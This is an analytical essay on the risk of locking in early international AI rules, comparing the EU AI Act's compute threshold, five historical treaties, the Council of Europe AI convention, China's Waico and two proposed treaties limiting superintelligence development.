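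As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, then 28 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, an eleventh of the original amount. The estimate is uncertain, and its range implies a reduction by a factor of between 4 and nearly 50. Even at the low end, a model could be as capable as those lawmakers had in mind and still fall well below the threshold. The measure also excludes the compute a model uses while answering questions, which can greatly improve its answers.

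As developers spend more on training, models that no longer alarm anyone cross the compute threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt those models, but also more efficient ones that may be dangerous. Lowering it to cover the efficient models would bring in even more that alarm no one. No single threshold can correct both errors, because compute has become a worse guide to risk.

EU law provides for this better than most rules do. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other indicators, through a *delegated act*, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. This power to designate individual models may matter more than the power to change the threshold. The developer of a model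 above the threshold can, in turn, argue that the model does not pose such risks. A treaty with the same threshold would be much harder to correct if each change needed every party's consent.

### Why early standards may still be worth having

The AI Act's timetable is the best argument for writing standards early. After passing the law, the EU found it hard to apply because companies did not know what compliance would involve. A rough standard in 2025 might have let the rules start on time. Standards bodies could then have improved it with evidence from real audits, which nobody can collect before audits begin. Economists who study option value call this dependent learning.

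Standards are also easier to revise than treaties. An ISO standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating committee members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, and no parliament has to ratify it. But the process is still slow for a field like AI. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may issue its own "common specifications" if a standard is not ready, which would make it less dependent on the committees.

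If a law names a particular edition of a standard, that edition keeps its legal force until officials approve a new one, even if the standards committee has already replaced it. If the law refers to whatever edition is current, it stays up to date automatically, but an unelected committee can change what it requires. The EU names particular editions and reviews each before citing it. For AI, that seems the better choice, provided the Commission has enough technical staff to keep up with revisions.

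## How earlier treaties on uncertain subjects have aged

Governments signed agreements on poorly understood subjects long before AI. Five of these, dating from 1922 to 1998, are old enough to show which provisions became outdated and how the parties responded. They are well known because of how they turned out, so they can show how an early commitment becomes a problem, but not how often that happens.

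### Limits on warships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy set numerical limits on a strategic technology that was still changing, as a treaty limiting AI might. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the naval powers could agree only because Britain could no longer afford an arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

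The Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), mainly limited *capital ships*, the large warships with heavy guns that people then used to measure a navy's strength. In the long run, the United States and Britain could each have capital ships totaling 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns wider than 16 inches. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

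When the Washington Naval Treaty was signed in 1922, nobody knew whether aircraft and submarines would make battleships obsolete. The treaty allowed for this uncertainty by classing existing aircraft carriers as experimental, so that a navy could replace one at any time instead of waiting 20 years. It also provided for a conference, eight years after it took effect, to consider any changes that new technology required.

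The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but a navy could build as many smaller warships as it liked, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or had guns wider than eight inches. Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982) finds that these limits almost entirely determined the design of a new type of ship, the heavy cruiser. It proved of little use in the Second World War, which involved few of the gun battles it was meant for. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI might similarly lead companies to design the most capable models they could train just below the cap.

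By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a race to build cruisers. They and Japan prevented it with a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, which limited smaller warships and extended the pause in building battleships to the end of 1936. The three main powers updated their agreement before the planned conference was due, although France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships.

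The fleet ratio set by the Washington Naval Treaty caused more trouble than changes in technology did. According to Hall, a capital ship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier, partly because the treaty's limits and smaller budgets had slowed development. But Japanese nationalists and many naval officers resented being held to three-fifths of the American or British total, and the dispute weakened the Japanese politicians who wanted to cooperate with the West. Japan also reportedly built some cruisers about 3,000 tons over the limit.

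On December 29, 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it told the American government that it wanted to end the ratio system. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) regretted the decision but accepted that any nation "has the right not to renew a treaty". One party's notice ended the treaty for all five, so it expired at the end of 1936. By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a replacement that limited the size of ships but not of fleets.

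Japan left the naval treaties legally and without any immediate penalty. Britain had more to regret, because many of its factories for naval guns and armour had closed or merged for lack of orders, and the lost capacity did not return when the treaty ended. Hall also argues that by the 1930s the limits restrained the Western powers more than Japan. But even though the agreement lasted only 13 years, it spared Britain an expensive building race with the United States that Britain would have lost.

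### The ban on chewing coca leaf

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 is a better example of a rule that outlived its support in one country. It put coca leaf under the same main controls as cocaine, which comes from the leaf. Many people in the Andes chew coca leaf as a mild stimulant. A UN commission had visited Peru and Bolivia in 1949 and concluded that the habit was harmful, though it had little good medical evidence. Article 49 required countries to end coca chewing within 25 years of the convention taking effect, which meant by December 1989.

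Bolivia joined the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs in 1976, under a military government, without reserving the right to allow coca chewing. Its 2009 constitution protected coca as part of the national heritage. That year Bolivia proposed deleting the ban on chewing from the convention. The amendment would have taken effect automatically if no party had objected within 18 months, but nearly 20 objected, including the United States and Britain.

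Bolivia then left the convention on January 1, 2012, and rejoined in February 2013 with a reservation that allows people to chew coca, and grow it for chewing, on Bolivian territory. Blocking the reservation required objections from a third of the other parties, about 60 countries, but only 15 objected. The change took Bolivia almost four years of diplomacy, including 13 months outside the treaty, and the rule stayed the same for every other country. The UN's drug control board complained that other states could copy the manoeuvre to escape any duty they disliked.

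Leaving a treaty and rejoining with a reservation, as Bolivia did with the drug convention, would seldom help a government that regretted a promise about AI in a trade agreement. Bolivia could rejoin because the convention is open to all countries and has a rule for accepting late reservations. A country that left a trade agreement would normally need the other members' consent to return, and they could ask for something in exchange.

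Other countries have broken the drug convention and remained members. Uruguay in 2013 and Canada in 2018 legalised recreational cannabis, which the convention does not allow, and no other party has brought a case against them. Bolivia may not have needed to take so much trouble to stay within the law, although a poorer country that relies on foreign aid might reasonably expect harsher treatment than Canada.

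### The lists in the climate convention

The UN climate convention of 1992 set few firm duties because governments disagreed about how serious climate change would be and what it would cost to prevent. But it did sort countries into lists. Annex I named the industrialised countries, including the former communist states of Europe, that were to take the lead in cutting emissions. Annex II named the richer members of that group, which also had to help pay for action in developing countries.

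The negotiators knew the lists might go out of date and required the parties to review them by the end of 1998. But moving a country required its approval. A few countries asked to join Annex I, and Turkey persuaded the others to remove it from Annex II. China, South Korea, Singapore and the rich Gulf states stayed off both lists. China produced about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992 and nearly a third by the early 2020s.

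In 1997 the parties made the division between industrialised and developing countries harder to change by building it into the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets only for the first group. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The division may not have been decisive, since opponents of climate policy might have found another reason to reject the protocol.

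The Paris Agreement of 2015 bypassed the lists, rather than amending them, by having every country propose its own target. The old division persists in arguments about money. In 2024 governments agreed on a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead and others only encouraged to contribute.

These lists persisted mainly because a majority of the convention's parties wanted them, rather than because of lock-in. Roughly four-fifths of the parties are on neither list, and most of them have defended the distinction. They point out that the listed countries caused most of the warming up to 1992 and are still richer on average.

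### The WTO's temporary ban on digital customs duties

In May 1998, WTO members made a temporary commitment to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", which they then had to renew about every two years. Few products crossed borders digitally at the time, so governments gave up very little.

The governments that promised not to charge duty on "electronic transmissions" did not define the term, as Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*. India, Indonesia and South Africa argued that the promise covered only the signal, so a government could still charge duty on the film or software it carried. The EU, Japan, Canada and others thought the promise covered the content too. On that reading, it would presumably cover a subscription to a foreign AI model.

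The disagreement mattered more as trade moved online. Some developing countries wanted the revenue, or wanted to protect their own digital companies from larger foreign ones. Others replied that duties would raise costs for local businesses and that a tax on consumption would work better. Members also came to treat renewal of the moratorium as a "hostage" for their aims in other negotiations, according to WITA's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14*. In 2022 they gave the moratorium a fixed expiry date for the first time, and in 2024 they agreed that it would end by March 31, 2026.

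At a meeting in Cameroon in March 2026, Brazil and Türkiye wanted to extend the moratorium for two years and the United States wanted nearly five. They failed to agree, and the moratorium expired on March 30, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). It had lapsed before, in 1999 and 2003, but only because wider talks had collapsed, and members later restored it. In May Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but the moratorium was still lapsed when the WTO's General Council met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) reported no real progress on any of the main subjects under negotiation.

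According to IISD, the failure also held up an unrelated plan for WTO reform, because members had made its formal adoption conditional on a deal over digital duties. But Jose does not expect many governments to start charging such duties soon. Customs officers would have to decide what a download is worth, where it comes from and when it crosses the border.

The kind of promise on offer has changed more. On March 28, a group of 67 WTO members announced a way to bring a separate agreement on electronic commerce into effect among themselves. Its ban on duties covers content, and they expect the ban to be permanent. Another group, which had 23 members by May, has promised not to charge duties on one another's transmissions. The United States has also obtained permanent promises from several countries in its tariff deals. Jose warns that some of the new commitments may lack the exceptions that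 trade agreements usually contain.

Many countries have replaced the moratorium, a vague and temporary promise that nobody could enforce through WTO disputes, with broader and more lasting commitments. Its expiry only partly explains this, since negotiators had been working on the electronic commerce agreement for years. But fear that the moratorium would lapse made a permanent ban more important to them. The expiry date kept the choice open for governments that disliked the rule, but it also gave governments that liked it a reason to bind themselves more firmly elsewhere.

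### An early success in space

Governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, ten years after the first satellite and two years before anyone walked on the Moon. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and makes each government responsible for what its companies do there. More than 110 countries have joined and none has left. No country has claimed the Moon or is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit.

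Most writers on the subject count the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as a success, though it left a great deal open. It does not define where space begins, ban conventional weapons in orbit or missile attacks on satellites, or set specific rules on debris. It is also unclear whether a company that mines the Moon can own what it extracts. The United States decided in 2015 that its companies could, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle the question, but it has fewer than 20 parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

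The Outer Space Treaty may also have banned something neither superpower much wanted, since ground-based missiles were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than nuclear weapons in orbit. When the Soviet Union developed a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a circuit, the United States chose not to call it a breach. The ban may face a harder test because American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. That year Russia also vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban.

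Still, 1967 was a good time to agree, because no company had built a business on owning lunar land and neither superpower had to dismantle anything. A later negotiation would probably have been harder, as the failure of the Moon Agreement suggests.

### Why some adapted more easily

| Agreement | Unknown at signing | What it fixed | What changed | How the parties adapted | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
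| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Whether aircraft and submarines would replace battleships | Tonnage, gun sizes and the ratio between fleets | Competition moved to cruisers; Japan rejected the ratio | A second treaty in 1930, some cheating, then Japan's exit | Poorly designed ships and lost shipbuilding capacity |
| Single Convention, 1961 | How harmful coca chewing was | An end to chewing within 25 years | Bolivia gave coca constitutional protection | Bolivia left and rejoined with a reservation; others broke the rules on cannabis | Four years of diplomacy for Bolivia |
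| UN climate convention, 1992 | How bad warming would be and who would cause it | Lists of countries with extra duties | China and others grew richer and emitted far more | The Paris Agreement worked around the lists | Long disputes over who should cut emissions and pay |
| WTO moratorium, 1998 | How much trade would become digital | No customs duties on electronic transmissions | Digital trade grew and the revenue at stake rose | Repeated renewal, expiry in 2026, then separate deals | Delayed WTO reform and a patchwork of rules |
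| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | What countries and companies would do in space | No nuclear weapons in orbit and no national territory | Private companies, debris and plans for mining | National laws and differing interpretations | Important questions still unsettled |

How these treaties aged depended largely on what happened when the parties disagreed. Under the drug and climate conventions, the old rule stayed in force, so a small group could block Bolivia's amendment and a country could keep itself off a list. At the WTO, disagreement ended the rule, so a few members could end a promise that most of the others wanted to keep. Expiry by default would not suit every AI treaty. If a rule prevented a catastrophe, its members would not want one dissatisfied government to be able to end it for everyone.

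Rules that ranked countries caused more resentment than rules that applied equally to all. Japan objected to its place in the naval ratio, and American senators objected to a climate treaty that exempted China. An AI treaty that gave today's leading countries higher limits could meet the same resistance. Treaties that rank countries can still last, however. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons, and it has been in force since 1970 with only one withdrawal, which is disputed.

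Treaties also aged better when a dissatisfied party could get relief without ending the agreement for the others. Bolivia's reservation left the drug convention intact, whereas Japan's notice terminated the naval treaty for all five powers. Vague wording helped less reliably. It let countries with different views on mining stay in the Outer Space Treaty, but it left WTO members arguing over what they had promised each time they had to renew the promise.

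None of the five is a clear case of lock-in. The coca ban comes closest, because objections from fewer than a tenth of the parties were enough to stop Bolivia's amendment. But the other parties' silence doesn't prove that they wanted the change, and most of them probably didn't care much about coca.

This is less reassuring than it may seem. Historians notice a treaty when a government tries to change it or leaves. Governments that dislike a rule but think reform is hopeless may do neither, so the worst cases of lock-in may go unrecorded. The five agreements also cover such different subjects that they cannot show which feature made the difference. The naval treaty might have collapsed under any design once Japan had decided to expand in China.

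### Speed and verification

The naval treaty had some advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Hall points out that warships were easy to measure, hard to hide, slow to build and impossible to convert from civilian use. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, but their chips can either train a new model or run an existing one for customers. A finished model is easy to copy and move. The naval precedent is therefore a better guide to limits on data centres than to limits on what AI models can do.

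Checking compliance with an AI treaty could also expose more secrets than checking compliance with the 1922 treaty, which relied on governments to tell one another each new ship's size and construction dates. An AI inspector might need access to a model's weights or training process, and Leicht argues that the United States and China now guard these too closely to allow it. The Japanese cruisers suggest that relying on declarations alone is risky, even for something as visible as a ship.

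The difference in speed is larger still. The naval powers planned their technical review for eight years after the treaty took effect, which was reasonable when ship design changed slowly. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall about 4,000-fold in eight years. A country could also add computing capacity much faster than a navy could add ships. The fastest a leading AI data centre has been built so far is around four months, according to Finke.

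Leicht adds that governments may change their minds about AI while negotiating. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety and almost failed once politicians saw AI as an economic and security issue. Leicht therefore expects useful agreements to come only after a crisis, and advises preparing narrow proposals in advance. The naval treaty fits that expectation, since the arms race was already expensive by 1922. The Outer Space Treaty suggests the pattern isn't universal, because its members banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there.

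## Treaties that limit or govern AI directly

### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have written one binding treaty devoted to AI, and it is too general to lock in much. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024.

Most of the duties in the Council of Europe (2024) treaty require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on a subject such as privacy, equality or accountability, so a country whose laws already do enough need not change them. Several duties apply only "as appropriate", including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Article 16 is more specific and requires measures to identify and reduce risks, including, "where appropriate", testing AI systems before their first use. Each party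 must also consider banning any use of AI that it thinks incompatible with human rights or democracy, but each government decides for itself whether any use is incompatible.

The Council of Europe's AI convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and can change that choice at any time. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine the other measures, while the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model outside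 the convention's scope until release, unless its tests threatened people's rights.

A party can easily leave the treaty by notifying the Secretary General, and it need not give a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. Leaving would probably do the party little harm, since Schmidt found that exits from human rights treaties did not reduce cooperation on other subjects.

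The convention is not yet in force. According to the website of Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, it will take effect at least three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, but by October 23 only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified. The convention therefore cannot take effect before February 2027. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified.

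The EU has already shown that the convention does little to constrain a government. In June 2026, a month after the EU ratified it, the European Parliament voted to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The convention was not in force, but even if it had been, the delay would probably not have breached any of its articles.

Once in force, the convention could help a country defend its AI rules against foreign investors. A government could cite Article 16 as evidence that other countries regard testing before use as a normal precaution. Article 22 also lets parties give people more protection than the convention requires.

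### China's AI cooperation organisation

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (Waico), which China leads. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia. Indonesia hopes to gain training, infrastructure and more influence over global AI rules, according to *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026).

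An agreement that founds an organisation is normally a binding treaty, but it mostly binds members to procedures, such as how they vote and who pays. It usually leaves members' AI laws unchanged unless the organisation has the power to make rules for its members. There is no sign so far that Waico can tell a member how to regulate AI. Leaving could still become difficult, even without a legal duty to stay, because a country that built its data centres with Chinese help and trained its engineers on Chinese systems would find it expensive to switch.

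The United States may react more strongly to membership than China would to a departure. Indonesia, Malaysia and Cambodia all have tariff deals with the United States. Indonesia's deal requires it to communicate before signing some digital trade agreements. Waico does not appear to be a trade agreement, but the United States would decide whether Indonesia had complied. Analysts told Yuniar that membership could also limit Indonesia's access to American AI models.

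Leicht had predicted that an international AI effort led by China would very probably fail without equally strong American support, because smaller countries would fear losing access to American chips and models. The 29 signatures are weak evidence against that prediction. Countries may have joined because Waico requires little of them, and they might hesitate if it started making rules.

### A ban that is meant to be hard to leave

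Neither agreement limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Several researchers have proposed treaties that would. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher and his colleagues want to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers can build it safely. They think learning to do so could take decades.

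Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because these advances would make the limits less effective.

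The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, the same test as in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help the other parties certify that it could not build dangerous AI after it left. It would also have to hand over or destroy its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If credible evidence later emerged that it was trying to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no earlier withdrawal clause that goes this far.

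They made exit hard on purpose. Suppose two rivals agree to stop AI development, and either can leave on three months' notice with its data centres intact. Each has to prepare for the other to leave, so it keeps its engineers together and its next training run ready to start. The agreement slows both countries without making either feel secure. If it required them to give up their chips, a country that left would need years to catch up, and the other would have time to respond. In the source code example, a government benefited from being able to leave easily because it might regret its own promise. Here each party also wants leaving to be hard for the other, since it is relying on the other's promise.

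The clause would probably not work when it mattered most. A government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be more likely to cheat in secret or break the treaty openly than to spend a year handing over its chips. The exit terms would then restrain only governments honest enough to follow them. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of force is also least credible against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI.

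One proposal is to enforce a treaty through physical control as well as law. Two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or fit chips with locks that shut them down unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Even a superpower could then lose the use of its chips if it left the treaty. Current chips don't have these devices, and before accepting them a government would need to be very confident that nobody could trigger a switch by mistake or during an unrelated crisis.

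The treaty's amendment rules could create lock-in in the strict sense. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve any amendment unanimously. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. If every country except China came to think the limit unnecessary, China could keep it in place for all of them. The reverse problem is at least as serious for smaller countries, because the United States and China could tighten the rules for everyone, and a country that objected could leave only by giving up its chips.

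One advantage of such a small council is that two governments can change a rule faster than a hundred can, which matters because AI changes quickly. A technical body could also revise the training limits without a formal amendment, unless the council vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues want changes to require unanimity so that members cannot weaken the limits under short-term pressure.

### When a limit should loosen

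The draft has no fixed test for ending the ban. Its authors suggest waiting for a record of several years' success in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and for controls on misuse. Finke found that none of eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment specified what it would have to achieve in order to end. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave before the agreement has achieved its goal.

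Finke uses the term *relaxation condition* for an event or finding that would loosen a limit on AI, and judges each kind of condition by four criteria. From most to least important in Finke's view, they are accuracy (how well the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen), sovereignty (how much control the parties keep), verifiability (how easily everyone can tell that the condition has been met) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

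| What loosens the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, at one country's discretion | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
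| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have fallen by then. Counting incidents has a more serious problem, because the systems in use under a limit would be weaker than those the limit prevents. Several years with few incidents might therefore be weak evidence of what would happen without the limit. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also deliberately cause an incident. Finke's high rating of incident counts for verifiability seems generous, since people often disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

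Progress in safety is rated highest for accuracy but is hard to turn into a test. In one case that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them found a way to do so on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had relied on the first test, its parties would have loosened the limit because of a result that was soon overturned.

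Governments could ask a council of experts to judge instead, but they might not accept its answer, because one government may worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI. Finke expects states to see a binding expert verdict as a loss of sovereignty, which would make them less willing to sign.

Since no condition does well on every criterion, Finke recommends starting with a limit on training compute and working out the conditions later. The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted any by the end of the five years, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement expire. Any party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

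| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Limits on research | Yes | None assumed |
| Who must agree to loosen the limit | The United States and China | All parties, or a chosen group of them |
| If they cannot agree | The limit stays | The limit ends |
| Notice to leave | 12 months | 4 months |
| What a leaver gives up | Its large groups of AI chips and chip-making equipment | Nothing specified |

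The two proposals disagree less about withdrawal than they appear to. Finke assumes that some country outside the agreement could build advanced AI, and wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. If no such country existed, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues would instead stop such a country, first by denying it chips and in the end by force. Whether members need a quick exit therefore depends on how well they can restrain countries outside the agreement.

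### Two futures for the five-year plan

Suppose Finke's agreement is in force and researchers develop reliable safety methods in its second year. The parties would not have to vote on conditions until the fifth year, although they could agree sooner. If they waited, they would lose three years of benefits from better AI. They could not properly use the withdrawal clause, because progress on safety does not jeopardise a country's supreme interests.

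The real loss would probably be smaller. In year two, people would know only that the methods looked promising, not that they were reliable. If governments wanted a three-year record of success, they wouldn't be ready to loosen the limit until year five anyway. Political disagreement could delay them longer than the wait for evidence. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that was behind at the start of the limit might dispute good evidence, because lifting the limit would let the leader pull ahead again. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could lift the ban as soon as both were satisfied, but either could refuse indefinitely.

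If the parties still disagreed about the conditions at the end of the fifth year, it would probably be because the evidence on safety was poor, which is a reason to keep the limit. But the limit would end unless they agreed to extend it, so a single government could end it for all the others, as a few WTO members did with the ban on digital customs duties. Companies that expected this would buy chips and plan data centres in advance, as Finke acknowledges, so development could speed up sharply on the day the limit ended.

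The limit would also have weakened by then, because Finke's plan does not restrict research. If training became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model trained at the limit five years into the agreement would be as capable as one that would have needed about 240 times as much computing power at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to stop AI from becoming more capable. The weakening of the limit makes the first future less harmful and the second more dangerous.

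Whether a limit should stay or end by default depends mainly on how likely a disaster is. Suppose the world loses 1 unit of benefit each year under the limit, and lifting it before the safety problem is solved brings a 10% chance of losing 100 units. The expected loss from lifting it too early is 10 units, so the parties should keep the limit if they expect a solution within ten years. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, they should keep it for no more than one year. These numbers are invented, but governments' estimates of the risk could easily differ by that much. A lower estimate favours Finke's expiry date, and a higher one favours a limit that stays until the parties agree to lift it.

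Finke mentions letting a chosen group of parties decide for everyone. This would help in both futures, because one small country could not end the limit or hold up its relaxation. Countries outside the group would have the same complaint as under the other draft, though Finke's exit terms would at least let them leave with their chips.

### Whether to negotiate before governments are ready

No government has proposed either agreement, and some writers think it would be a mistake to try. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States leads in AI and that accepting binding limits would only help its rivals. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" AI means when people within a single country do not. They worry that a treaty could weaken American protections for free speech. They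 support talks on AI safety, but not binding constraints on American AI.

Most of these objections would apply to an AI treaty at any time. One of the two main ones, that rivals would catch up, depends on the limit binding only the United States. If inspectors could confirm that China had stopped too, the American lead would be largely safe. The other, that governments disagree about values, is a stronger objection to the Council of Europe convention, which sets out broad principles, than to a limit on computing power. Two governments can agree on how to measure computing power without agreeing about fairness, but they would still have to agree that the danger justified the limit. McBride and Thierer thought research had shown that many of the fears were exaggerated. They wrote in January 2025, so that research covered much weaker models than today's.

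The main disagreement is over verification. McBride and Thierer, like Leicht, doubt that inspectors would get the access they needed. Scher and colleagues would mainly track chips, which are specialised, expensive and made by few companies, but would also interview researchers and put inspectors inside data centres. Both sides expect powerful AI to become cheaper to train. McBride and Thierer conclude that a treaty would be unenforceable, but Scher and colleagues want to act quickly, while training still needs thousands of chips in large buildings that are hard to hide.

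Leicht doubts that early agreements are possible, whatever their merits. The United States can already regulate most leading developers through its own laws, so it needs little from a treaty. Smaller countries have little to offer it, and their proposals can look like attempts to slow the leaders down. Leicht's preferred model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which China and Russia both supported. It addressed one danger from one country, and everyone understood the threat.

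Waiting for a crisis also risks premature commitment. Leaders who meet right after a disaster will know a lot about that disaster but may overlook the next one. Voters will be frightened, and experts may have little say. Leicht recognises this danger and compares it to the Treaty of Versailles, which politicians wrote in anger after the First World War. The narrow proposals Leicht recommends should therefore also be separable, so that leaders can adopt some without accepting all of them. The Iran deal, which did not last, is also a warning.

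The strongest argument for starting early is that negotiation takes a long time. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that more than ten years passed between the first UN talks on supervising nuclear material and the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States will probably not have that long for AI, so Baker sees good reason for a small group to conclude a minimal agreement "as quickly as possible" and open it to others later. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons and to work towards a global ban, which governments signed in 1993. The 1990 agreement never entered into force, but it probably made the global one easier to reach.

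A small agreement among American allies would be easier to reach but would leave out China. Its members could coordinate export controls on chips, but they could not be sure that Chinese companies had stopped training larger models. Countries that did not help write it might also refuse to join later. Baker suggests offering them access to advanced AI in return for accepting its limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear power.

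Waiting also makes some agreements harder to verify. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread to more places and governments to build secret data centres as they recognise what AI is worth. In their view, inspectors could check fairly easily that nobody was training a large new model. Once someone has trained a dangerous one, inspectors would have to check what people use it for, which is harder and more intrusive. In August 2025 they did not think existing systems could do much to advance superintelligence research. Models have become much more capable since then, so this reason for acting early may already be weaker, and the monitoring a treaty would need may already be more intrusive.

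These positions conflict less over the next year than over the next decade. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept a ban now, and they outline a gradual path that starts with hotlines between American and Chinese officials, joint research on verification and advance notice of large training runs. Leicht wants proposals ready for a crisis, and tested verification methods would make those proposals more useful. These steps commit governments to little, so the option value of waiting is a poor reason to delay them. It is a better reason to delay the ban itself, but only if governments could still verify a ban later.

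### Locking in too much restraint or too little

A treaty could lock in too much restraint if its limit remained after the danger had passed. People would go without medicines and other benefits that better AI might have produced. A veto is the most obvious thing that could keep the limit in place, but commercial interests could too. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, including those trained above the new limit. The companies that own these models could go on selling them, while no competitor could legally train a rival of the same size. The ban would also stop the owners from building something better, but some might still prefer a protected market and lobby to keep the ban.

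Institutions could also resist change, because the budgets of the inspectors, the technical body and the intelligence agencies that track researchers would all depend on the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse this monitoring to control its own people. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give ten people or fewer unrivalled power. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is a realistic prospect. If it turned out to be impossible, the world would have accepted the monitoring unnecessarily.

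A treaty could also lock in too little restraint. The Council of Europe convention leaves defence and most research outside its scope, and governments might treat it as proof that they had dealt with AI. Any party may adopt stricter protections at home, but those rules do not bind the others. If the parties later wanted common limits on research, the countries that had benefited from the exclusion would have a reason to keep it.

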